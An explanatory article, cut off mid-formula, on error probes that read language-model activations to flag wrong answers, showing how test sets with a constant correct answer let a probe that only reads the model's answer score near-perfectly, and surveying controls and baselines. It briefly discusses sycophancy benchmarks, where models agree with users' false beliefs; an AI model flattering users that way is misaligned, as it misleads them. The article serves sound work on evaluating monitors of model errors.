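# Error probes that read the model's answer instead of its errors

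## Error probes and how they are scored

An error probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong, then run it on new ones. Since 2022 they have built these or similar probes for trivia questions, arithmetic, code and calls to software tools, and some of the reported scores are nearly perfect. But on some test sets, a probe can score that high just by detecting which answer the model is about to give, without detecting anything about the mistake.

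### What the activations contain

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in many models of around seven billion parameters. The vector initially represents the token and its position. It then passes through a series of layers, often 32 in a model of that size. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes the current token alone. Both add their output to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

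The running vector is the residual stream, and "activations" is the general word for the numbers in it and in the components around it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \text{all updates from layers } 1 \text{ to } \ell$

A model passes information from one layer or position to the next only through its activation vectors. If it is about to write "yes", then by the last layer the vector at the preceding token must contain the information needed to produce "yes". The same is true of any answer that doesn't come down to random sampling. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vector also contains a sign that the answer is wrong.

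### Fitting a probe

Take the question "Is 91 a prime number?" The correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. Call the correct answer the ground truth, *g*. Call the answer the model gives the emitted answer, *a*. The error label, *e*, is 1 if *a* differs from *g* and 0 if they match. With a second question, "Is 97 a prime number?", where the correct answer is yes, all four combinations are possible:

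| Question | Ground truth *g* | Emitted answer *a* | Error label *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | no | no | 0 |
| Is 91 prime? | no | yes | 1 |
| Is 97 prime? | yes | yes | 0 |
| Is 97 prime? | yes | no | 1 |

Over these four rows, *a* alone gives no information about *e*. It becomes informative when every question in the set has the same correct answer, which causes the problem described in the next section.

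To make training data, you run the model on questions with known answers, save the vector at one token and layer, and compare each answer with the answer key to get *e*. The comparison can be crude. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) generally counted an answer as correct if the key's wording appeared in it before any wrong alternative, and they left out refusals. The choice of token matters a lot. Some researchers use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and others use a token in or after the answer.

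The usual classifier is logistic regression. It learns one weight for each entry in the vector plus a constant, and computes

$p(e = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, give a typical modern recipe. They take the vector at the last token of the model's output, rescale each entry to zero mean and unit variance, and fit the regression with a penalty on large weights. They train on 70% of the examples, test on the other 30%, and fit a separate probe for each layer they recorded.

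The penalty and the held-out test are both necessary. Yeats and colleagues had 750 examples per model, about 525 of them for training, while a vector can have thousands of entries. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training data means very little.

A simpler method is the difference of means. You average the vectors for wrong answers, average those for correct answers, and subtract. The score for a new answer is the dot product of its vector with that difference. The method has no weights to optimize, but it ignores correlations between vector entries that logistic regression can use.

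More elaborate classifiers usually perform little better than linear probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success from activations taken before the model answers, found that small neural networks gave little or no improvement under standard decoding. They helped more when the model reasoned at length first. In one case, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, they raised the score from 0.64 to 0.76.

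Some "correctness" probes aren't trained on the model's own answers. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and feeds both to the model as text. The label then describes the supplied answer, which the model may not have given itself. Results from that design don't necessarily apply to error probes.

### AUROC

The scores in that last comparison are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

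Suppose a probe scores five answers, two of them wrong:

| Answer | Error label *e* | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 |

Two wrong answers and three correct ones make six pairs. A outranks B, D and E. C outranks D and E but loses to B. The probe gets five pairs out of six, so its AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

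AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error. It also doesn't require a threshold, whereas accuracy does. Flagging everything scored above 0.5 in this example would catch A, wrongly flag B and miss C, for an accuracy of only 60%. Accuracy can also be misleading when errors are rare. If nine answers in ten are correct, a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

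AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes it useful for comparing models but can mislead someone running a monitor. When errors are rare, even a respectable probe can raise mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a probe with a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the correct ones raises 116 flags, 98 of which are false alarms. Yeats and colleagues therefore also report how many false alarms their probes raise at a 90% catch rate.

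The more important limitation is that the two answers in a pair normally come from different questions. Anything that tends to differ between wrong and correct answers will therefore help a probe rank them, such as the question's difficulty or topic, the answer's length, or which answer the model gave. AUROC counts a correct ranking the same whether it comes from these features or from signs of the error itself.

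### Why people want them, and the early results

Linear probes are appealing partly because they need little computation: the model computes its activations anyway, and the probe adds one dot product. Yeats and colleagues describe probes as a way to flag possible errors without running the model again or consulting an outside checker. They tested them on tool calls, where a model writes a command for other software to execute. A call with a plausible but wrong value can go unnoticed in ordinary logs. For most of the models they analyzed, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80 across most layers. Perplexity, which measures how little probability a model assigned to its own output, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models of about eight billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

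However, a probe doesn't always beat the model's confidence. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probed six code-writing diffusion models, which produce text by gradually removing noise, and found no consistent advantage over confidence.

The other, more speculative attraction of probes is that they might show that a model registers mistakes it does not report. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) offered a reason to expect this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue differently from one that states the reverse, perhaps by calling the claim an old misconception. A model that predicts the continuation well therefore needs some internal trace of whether the last statement was true.

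A little earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had trained models to predict the probability that the models could answer a given question. They retrained the whole model along with an added output, whereas a probe in today's sense leaves the model frozen. Their largest classifier, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

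Kadavath and colleagues also worried that the classifier might just be measuring how hard each question was. To check, they took two models trained on different data and looked at questions that only one of them got right. Each model's predicted probability was about six percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right, so there was some signal specific to the model, but not a lot.

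Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a frozen model's activations, using 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They always tested the classifier on a topic it had not seen. Half the statements were true, and average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for another. The models had not written these statements, however, and on 245 sentences that one of them did write, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It reached 71% only after the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that the representations of truth such classifiers read rely on superficial resemblance.

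Orgad and colleagues then probed models' own free-form answers, using four models and ten datasets. Their main finding was that probes work best at the end of the exact answer, which is the end of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Most earlier work had probed other tokens, often the last token of the response. For one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on math problems. Across the ten datasets, that probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75, on questions that come with supporting documents, to 0.97, on judging whether film reviews are positive. Across all four models, the lowest AUROC was 0.65.

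These probes generalized poorly across datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, most scores were above 0.5, though their measure also counted a reversed ranking as a success. This apparent evidence of a general truthfulness signal mostly disappeared when they subtracted the score of a simple baseline built from the model's output logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

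One of their experiments holds up better against the worry about question difficulty. They sampled 30 answers to the same question and used the probe to pick one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the math problems from 55%, with the model's default answer, to 70%. A majority vote among the samples reached 57%. Since every candidate answered the same question, the probe can't have gained anything from detecting which questions were hard.

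### What a good score leaves open

Researchers probed for grammar before they probed for errors, and they ran into a problem that still applies. A probe that labels parts of speech may find grammar in the activations, or it may just learn the task itself. To test this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same each time the word appeared. These tags carry no grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing words.

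A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores selectivity. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe is much more selective, with a gap of 26.0 points against 4.5.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, also cautions that a successful probe shows only a correlation between the activations and a label. Because researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, its success doesn't show that the model uses the property to produce its output. An error probe with a high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the model uses an internal error signal, and changing the activations along the probe's direction may not fix the mistakes.

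A probe may also have found something other than the property its label names. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested this with activations that contained another feature but not the concept being probed for. When the feature and the concept were uncorrelated in the data, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation, although the concept was still absent from the activations. For an error probe, the emitted answer is an obvious candidate for that other feature.

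Testing for selectivity does little to rule out a probe that reads the model's answer instead of its errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. I would not go that far for error labels, because random labels expose a probe that memorizes, and a probe that picks up the coming answer has no need to memorize anything. It could do very well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and so appear highly selective.

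A control has to target the particular shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, which position cannot explain.

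## Why a constant correct answer makes the error label a copy of the answer

In a yes/no task, the ground truth and the emitted answer together determine the error label. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The error label is then the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

$e = a \oplus g$

Suppose every question in a test set asks whether a composite number, such as 87 or 91, is prime. The correct answer is always "no", so $g = 0$ and the formula reduces to $e = a$. The model is wrong exactly when it answers "yes". A probe that only detects whether the model is about to answer "yes" will therefore rank every wrong answer above every correct one, for an AUROC of 1.0. We call such a probe an answer reader because its score depends only on which answer the model gives.

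The same probe, with the same weights, can be run on questions about 97, 89 and 53, which are all prime. Here $g = 1$ and $e = 1 - a$, so every error is a "no". The probe still gives its high scores to "yes", which is now always correct, so its AUROC is 0.0. The same arithmetic applies to real probes, which read the answer imperfectly. If a probe scores a "yes" above a "no" 97% of the time on both sets, its AUROC is 0.97 on the composites and 0.03 on the primes.

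| Probe | Truth always "no" | Truth always "yes" | Even mix, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reader (high score for "yes") | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect error reader | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

You will see the reversal only if you keep the probe fixed. A new probe fitted on the primes will learn that "no" means error and score 1.0 again. You would also miss the reversal with a measure that counts a reversed ranking as a success, as Orgad and colleagues' cross-dataset measure did.

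The same thing happens with more than two options. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and counts a choice as wrong if it differs from the reference answer. If the reference were option C for every item, a probe would only have to detect whether the model was about to write "C". Suppose the correct letter then changes to A, the wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D, and the probe gives the same high score to everything except C. Wrong answers B and D tie with the correct answer, and C ranks below it, so the AUROC is 0.33. A reader could mistake that for poor generalization, whereas 0.0 would make most people suspicious.

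### The answer reader's score on mixed data

Most test sets contain both correct answers, and an answer reader then scores somewhere between 0 and 1. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of wrong answers that are "yes", and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of correct answers that are "yes". Pick one wrong answer and one correct answer at random. The answer reader ranks them properly when the wrong one is "yes" and the correct one is "no", which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). When both answers are the same, the scores tie, which counts as half. Adding these up gives

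$\text{AUROC} = \dfrac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$

Take 1,000 questions where the truth is "no" for 900 and "yes" for 100, and a model that gets 20% of each group wrong:

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |

TPR is 180/200, or 0.9, and FPR is 80/800, or 0.1. The answer reader's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though its only information about errors is the answer itself.

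That AUROC is 0.90 because the true answer is "no" for 90% of the questions. Whenever the model errs at the same rate on both groups, the answer reader's AUROC equals the share of questions whose true answer is "no", whatever the error rate. It would still be 0.90 with 2% errors instead of 20%. So AUROC can depend heavily on that share, even though it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

Balancing the truths between "yes" and "no" reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the truth is "no" for 500 questions and "yes" for the other 500, and the model gets 40% of the first group wrong but only 5% of the second. It gives 200 wrong "yes" answers, 25 wrong "no" answers, 475 correct "yes" answers and 300 correct "no" answers. TPR is 0.89, FPR is 0.61, and the answer reader's AUROC is about 0.64. A model that leans toward "yes" makes most of its mistakes by answering "yes", so its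 answer still helps predict whether it is wrong.

### Where constant-answer slices come from

A constant-answer slice is a subset of a test set in which every item has the same correct answer. Researchers usually end up with one unintentionally, because they want to study a kind of mistake that is only possible when the correct answer has a particular value.

Questions about absent objects are a good example. Vision-language models, which take an image along with text, sometimes describe things that aren't in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark called POPE to measure this. It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the correct answer is "yes" if the object is present and "no" if it is absent. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes the benchmark's three splits of 3,000 questions each,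 half "yes" and half "no". The splits differ in how they pick the absent objects. The adversarial split, for instance, might ask about skis in a snowboarding scene.

POPE's correct answers therefore vary, both overall and within each split. But only the questions about absent objects can catch a model inventing an object, and a researcher interested in hallucination might reasonably keep just those. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 14,216 yes/no questions about images, and all 4,924 of its "existence" questions similarly ask about an absent object.

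When the correct answer is always "no", a "no" answer can't be wrong. The published results show this effect in precision, the share of a model's "no" answers that are correct. On the existence questions, precision was between 99.7% and 100% for all nine models, even though one model said "no" to only 9.4% of the questions and GPT-4V said "no" to 89.6%.

AMBER's other two categories have mixed truths. They ask about attributes, such as an object's color or number, and about relations, meaning whether two objects are in direct contact. Wang, Wang and colleagues break their results down by category, as benchmark papers often do, and their figures for the model LLaVA-1.5 are detailed enough to work out what an answer reader would score on its errors:

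| AMBER questions | Truth is "no" | Errors when truth is "no" | Errors when truth is "yes" | Answer reader's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 100% | 28% | none possible | 1.00 |
| Attribute | 50% | 49% | 7% | 0.61 |
| Relation | 41% | 40% | 16% | 0.48 |
| All | 66% | 38% | 9% | 0.73 |

The attribute questions are close to the invented example above, with the correct answers evenly split and the model leaning heavily toward "yes". On the relation questions, the model has the same leaning, but "yes" is correct more often, so its answer is almost useless for predicting its errors. An error probe that scored 0.75 on all of AMBER for this model would have barely beaten a baseline that uses only the model's answers. If that probe's results were reported by category, a very high score on existence could be mistaken for its greatest success.

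A less extreme skew in the correct answers can also matter. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) evaluates detectors on POPE, with three present and three absent objects per image, and on a second set built from Pascal VOC images, with one present and three absent. The correct answer is "no" for three-quarters of the questions in the second set, so a probe that reads only the model's answer would score 0.75 there if the model erred equally often on both kinds of question.

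*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) divides its whole benchmark into subsets in which every question has the same correct response. For each image, one question is about an object that is present, one is about a random absent object, and one is about an absent object that would fit the scene. A fourth is worded as if that last object were there, for example by asking what logo is on a batter's cap when there is no cap. On one version of the benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the four types of question, in that order, was 92.5%, 97.9%, 86.8% and 59.3%.

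Reporting accuracy this way makes sense because it shows which kind of question causes the mistakes, but it would be a bad way to report an error probe. A probe that reads only the model's answer and treats "yes" as a sign of error would score 0.0 on the present objects and 1.0 on both sets of absent ones.

The question about the cap is a false-premise question, and the only correct response is to reject the premise. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) has many of these, such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of one that is present. Under its grading instructions, a bare "yes" or "no" is incorrect and a statement that the object is absent is correct. False-premise questions are also common in text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives models facts about invented star systems and asks them to confirm a false version, such as a width of 500 thousand kilometers for a star whose stated width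 is 412 thousand. The question ends with "Is that right?", and the correct answer is always "no".

The constant correct answer can also be a type of response, such as declining to answer. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images that each lack the detail the model has to report, such as a clock without hands. Any specific answer is therefore a hallucination, and the correct response is to decline or express uncertainty. A probe could score perfectly on these images by detecting whether the model is about to give a specific answer. On ordinary clocks, where declining would be the mistake, the same probe would rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than refusals.

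Sycophancy tests, which check whether a model goes along with a user's false beliefs, can hide the constant even better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, took 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches and added a line such as "I believe the answer is Yes." Their questions don't all have the same correct answer. But when the stated belief is wrong, every wrong "yes" or "no" agrees with the user and every correct one disagrees. A probe that detects agreement would score 1.0 on those prompts. Liu and colleagues also ask each question with a correct belief, and there the same probe would score 0.0. (Models could answer "uncertain" too, which the researchers counted separately.)

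Some false-premise data avoids the problem by including ordinary questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses CREPE, a dataset whose test split has 3,004 questions, 751 of them with false presuppositions. For each model, the researchers drew 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without, then asked the model whether each question rested on a false premise. The correct answer varies, but it would be constant if they had kept only the false-presupposition questions.

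### Faults in fitting and faults in testing

Constant-answer data causes trouble both when you fit a probe and when you test it, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

If we plot the emitted answer *a* against the ground truth *g*, the four possible combinations are the corners of a square. The two kinds of wrong answer are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two kinds of correct answer. A linear probe therefore can't detect errors from *a* and *g* alone when *g* varies. It also needs a direction in the activations that represents the mismatch between *a* and *g*. But if *g* is constant, only two corners remain, and the direction that represents the answer is enough to separate them.

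The activations may well contain directions for mismatches between the model's answer and the correct one. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments in which linear probes recovered XORs of seemingly unrelated features, such as whether a statement was true and whether the word "banana" was present. One participant in the discussion argued that basic features are probably more salient than XORs, meaning that they account for more of the variation in the activations. If that applies here, a probe fitted on constant-answer data will mostly pick up the answer even when the activations also contain a true error signal. Both would predict the labels perfectly, but the answer would be easier to learn.

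A probe can also easily read the answer near the point where the model writes it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a related concern about probes meant to detect when a model has settled on an answer. Just before the model mentions one of the options, such a probe may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than a decision. The paper recommends measuring how well a probe can predict the mention at the same position and checking that the final-answer signal survives this comparison.

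Research on sycophancy gives some idea of how closely the two signals can overlap. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used differences of means to find one direction for agreeing with a user's wrong claims and another for agreeing with right ones. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25.

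A probe fitted on an early layer using only wrong claims would therefore probably learn to flag any agreement, whether the claim is wrong or true. A later layer contains the information to distinguish the two cases, but a probe fitted without true claims is not penalized for ignoring it.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar overlap in a steering direction, which is a vector that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change a model's behavior. The activations distinguished agreement with false claims from agreement with facts, but the steering direction projected almost equally onto both. Steering still sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of hard facts stayed above 70%. So geometric overlap alone doesn't determine how steering will change behavior. But a probe's score is just a projection onto the probe's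 direction, so a direction that overlaps equally with both kinds of agreement will generally score them similarly.

Fitting on varied data avoids this fault, but it doesn't make a constant-answer test informative. On an all-"no" slice, *e* and *a* are the same for every item, so an answer reader and an error reader can both score 1.0, however you fitted them. A low score is more informative, because a probe that scores 0.6 there reads neither the error nor the answer well.

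A probe that detects errors is a realistic possibility. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model three-digit additions, where the correct answer changes from item to item. Simple probes recovered both the number the model was going to write and the correct sum from the model's activations, even when the model's answer was wrong. A probe could in principle compare the two numbers. A test on sums that all came to 798 couldn't show whether it did, because the probe could pass just by recognizing whether the model was about to write "798".

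The reverse problem occurs when the emitted answer is constant. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked whether each one did. The model answered "yes" every time. With $a = 1$ throughout, $e = 1 - g$, so the error label is a reversed copy of the ground truth. An answer reader would score 0.5 because it would give every item the same score.

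A probe for whether the conclusion was valid reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in training. Reversing its scores makes it an error probe with the same AUROC, but it still detects validity rather than the model's mistakes as such. If the model began answering "no" every time, all its errors would be on valid conclusions, and the error probe's AUROC would fall to 0.036.

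### Why repeated samples of one question are usually harmless

Some researchers sample many answers to the same question and test whether a probe can pick out the wrong ones. The correct answer is constant within each question, but this usually isn't a problem if the probe learned from other questions with different correct answers and the test also covers a range of answers.

Suppose you sample 30 answers to "Is 91 a prime number?" and 30 to "Is 97 a prime number?" A probe that reads only the answer and treats "yes" as the error has an AUROC of 1.0 on the first question and 0.0 on the second, so its average over equal numbers of both kinds of question is 0.5. This shortcut is even less useful for open-ended questions. A probe may learn from one question that "Paris" was correct, but that won't help it judge "Hartford" as the capital of Connecticut. This is another reason to trust the experiment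 in which Orgad and colleagues chose among 30 answers to each math problem.

Two recent studies use this design and keep training and test questions separate. In its follow-up experiments, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* subtracts the average activation for each programming problem, keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold, and measures how often a passing attempt outscores a failing attempt at the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also scores each answer with a probe that was not trained on its question. Early in the model's reasoning, the hidden states added little across questions to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

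The protection disappears if you fit the probe on samples from the same question you test it on. The probe can then learn which answer is correct for that question and simply detect that answer in new samples. The same problem arises if you fit the probe on different questions that all have the same correct answer and the test questions have that answer too.

### Tests on actual error detectors

The clearest demonstration would show one frozen error probe's AUROC dropping from near 1 on questions whose correct answer is always "no" to near 0 on questions whose correct answer is always "yes". Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The reversal follows from the definitions for any probe that detects only the model's answer, but how closely real error probes resemble such a probe is an empirical question.

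Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, and their detector passed it. For each attention head in a vision-language model, they measured how much attention went to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They compared these amounts with the head's usual values on accurate tokens, then gave the deviations to a logistic regression. On yes/no questions, they scored the token "Yes" or "No" itself, so the detector could easily pick up which answer the model gave.

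To test for this, the researchers forced the model's answers. For each of 9,000 POPE questions, they put "Yes" into the model's output once and "No" once, regardless of what it would have said. Every question therefore supplies one correct answer and one wrong one. Because POPE's correct answers are evenly split between "Yes" and "No", "Yes" is wrong exactly half the time, and a baseline that saw only the forced answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The researchers also compared "Yes" answers only with other "Yes" answers, and "No" answers only with other "No" answers. These comparisons gave AUROCs from 0.924 to 0.978, about the same as the detector's ordinary scores on POPE.

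That is strong evidence against answer reading on POPE. But the detector may partly be responding to an unexpected token, because a model that usually answers correctly would rarely have given the forced wrong answers itself. The model's probability for the forced token, used alone, produced AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.95 on POPE, depending on the model. Still, when Wang, Jin and colleagues reversed every answer their detector flagged, the models' F1 scores rose by an average of 2.8 points on POPE and 7.0 points on AMBER, so the detector does seem useful on answers the models chose themselves.

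The AMBER result is harder to interpret. The researchers report their control for POPE but not for AMBER, where about two-thirds of the correct answers are "no". If they forced both answers on every AMBER question, a detector that read only the answer would score about 0.66 overall and 1.0 on the existence questions. The existence questions also have distinctive wording, so a detector that recognized it could learn that "Yes" is always wrong there. Separating the training and test images, as the researchers did, wouldn't prevent this, because the same wording appears in both sets.

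Less direct evidence comes from ordinary text generation. Villuri and colleagues found that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states when they tested both on data unlike the training data. So the answer's text can account for a good score even when the answers vary more than "yes" and "no".

The closest thing to a published reversal involves a different shortcut. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) distinguishes an answer's correctness from self-judgement, the model's own verdict when asked afterwards whether the answer was right. The two usually agree, so the paper examines cases where they conflict. A direction that represents correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Directions fitted only to correctness labels did the opposite in all eight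 comparisons, so they scored below 0.5 as measures of correctness.

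## Checking the labels and baselines before trusting a score

You can find most of these problems without the probe's weights or the model's activations. The answer key and the model's answers are enough to tabulate the labels, fit a baseline, and calculate the highest score a probe could get from the answer alone. Comparing the probe with the model's confidence also requires the model's output probabilities. The table is a good place to start, because a bad result there can make the other checks pointless.

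### Tabulate the truth against the answer

For every slice that has its own score, count how often each correct answer occurs with each emitted answer. A yes/no task has four counts:

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is "yes" | correct | wrong |
| Truth is "no" | wrong | correct |

An empty row means the correct answer is constant, so the error label is a copy of the model's answer or its reverse. An empty column means the model always gave the same answer, like the small model that output "yes" 1,200 times, so the error label depends only on the truth. In both cases, the slice can't show whether a probe detects errors, so testing that requires different data.

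A single empty cell is less serious. If the model never says "no" when the truth is "yes", all of its "no" answers are correct, but its "yes" answers include both right and wrong ones. Only a comparison among those "yes" answers (a within-answer AUROC) can show that a probe does more than read the answer.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study claims that two models both get wrong. They measure the error rate only on false claims, so an "error" means accepting a false claim. They then test a detector only on claims that both models accepted. A probe that read only the models' answers would have an AUROC of 0.5 on those claims, so the detector's AUROC of 0.82 must come from something else. But among accepted claims, a shared error is just a false claim, and an ordinary truth probe did better than a classifier trained on both models'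 activations.

The data used to fit the probe needs its own table. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a problem with truth probes fitted only on truthful answers. The model's answer matches the truth in every example, so both "wrong" cells are empty and the fit can't show whether the probe has learned the answer or the truth. These probes still read the true answer in the model's middle layers, but their readings reversed in later layers.

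With more answer options, the table has a row and a column for each, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. Open-ended questions may each have a different correct answer, so it is more useful to tabulate response types, such as giving a specific answer or declining, and agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Such a table would show that the correct response type is always declining for the images of clocks without hands, and always disagreeing for the sycophancy prompts with false beliefs.

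If a paper doesn't print the table, you can rebuild it from the share of questions whose correct answer is "no" and the model's error rates on "yes" and "no" questions, as with the AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting reliability separately for "yes" and "no" questions, which supplies both error rates.

The table is only as accurate as the error labels. Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, and first marked them correct or incorrect by matching keywords. When two language models judged the same task instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so activations that represent wording will help predict them. This false signal persisted in tests on new kinds of problems. Some labeling mistakes matter less. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing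 Reasoning Failures* (2026) corrected labels that had marked some right answers as wrong, and its detection AUROCs rose by at most 0.004.

### Fit a baseline on the answer alone

The next step is to train a classifier that takes the emitted answer as input instead of activations. This input is a single 0 or 1 for a yes/no task and one indicator per option for multiple choice. The classifier should use the same training and held-out test examples as the probe.

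Brain-imaging researchers have a version of this rule. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) recommends taking the method used on the experimental data and running it unchanged on aspects of the experiment's design and on possible confounds. In one worked example, this exposed a mismatch between a balanced design and the way the data were split. The mismatch pushed accuracy systematically below chance.

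An answer-only baseline can fail in the same way. Suppose exactly half of the "yes" answers in the full dataset are wrong. If more than half of those in the held-out part are wrong, then fewer than half in the training part are. The baseline learns that "yes" tends to be correct, but in the held-out part it tends to be wrong. A baseline score well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the splits and shouldn't count in the probe's favor.

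If the baseline matches the probe, you have no evidence that the probe detects more than the answer. If the probe does better, the difference could still be due to chance. The usual check is a paired bootstrap, which draws a random sample of test items with replacement, scores the probe and the baseline on it, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times.

Longer answers need a richer baseline, because their form can reveal mistakes. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, used seven features of written math solutions, including the number of words, lines and digits and the size of the final number. Villuri and colleagues used ten features of written conclusions, covering length, format and completeness. With the better labels and the strict standard for correctness, their baseline scored 0.947 on a four-billion-parameter model, while the probe scored 0.818. The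 baseline did so well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

### The highest score an input allows

A fitted baseline shows how well one classifier can predict errors from the answer alone. You can also calculate the best that any predictor could do with the same information. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit for a medical task in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. The verifiers receive a patient's radiology report, a passage from a reference text and a statement about the patient, and must decide whether both sources support the statement. On one test set, a simple word-based baseline that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966, higher than all 12 general-purpose language models and publicly available verifiers in the comparison. A high score on that test set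 was therefore not evidence that a verifier used the report.

To apply their method to an error probe, choose an input, such as the emitted answer, and group the test items that share the same value. A predictor that sees only this input has to give everything in a group the same score. Score each group by its share of wrong answers and compute the AUROC as usual, counting ties as half. If group $k$ has $w_k$ wrong and $c_k$ correct answers, and the totals are $W$ and $C$, the result is

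$B = \dfrac{1}{WC}\left[\sum_k \tfrac{1}{2} w_k c_k + \sum_{k<l} \max(w_k c_l,\; w_l c_k)\right]$

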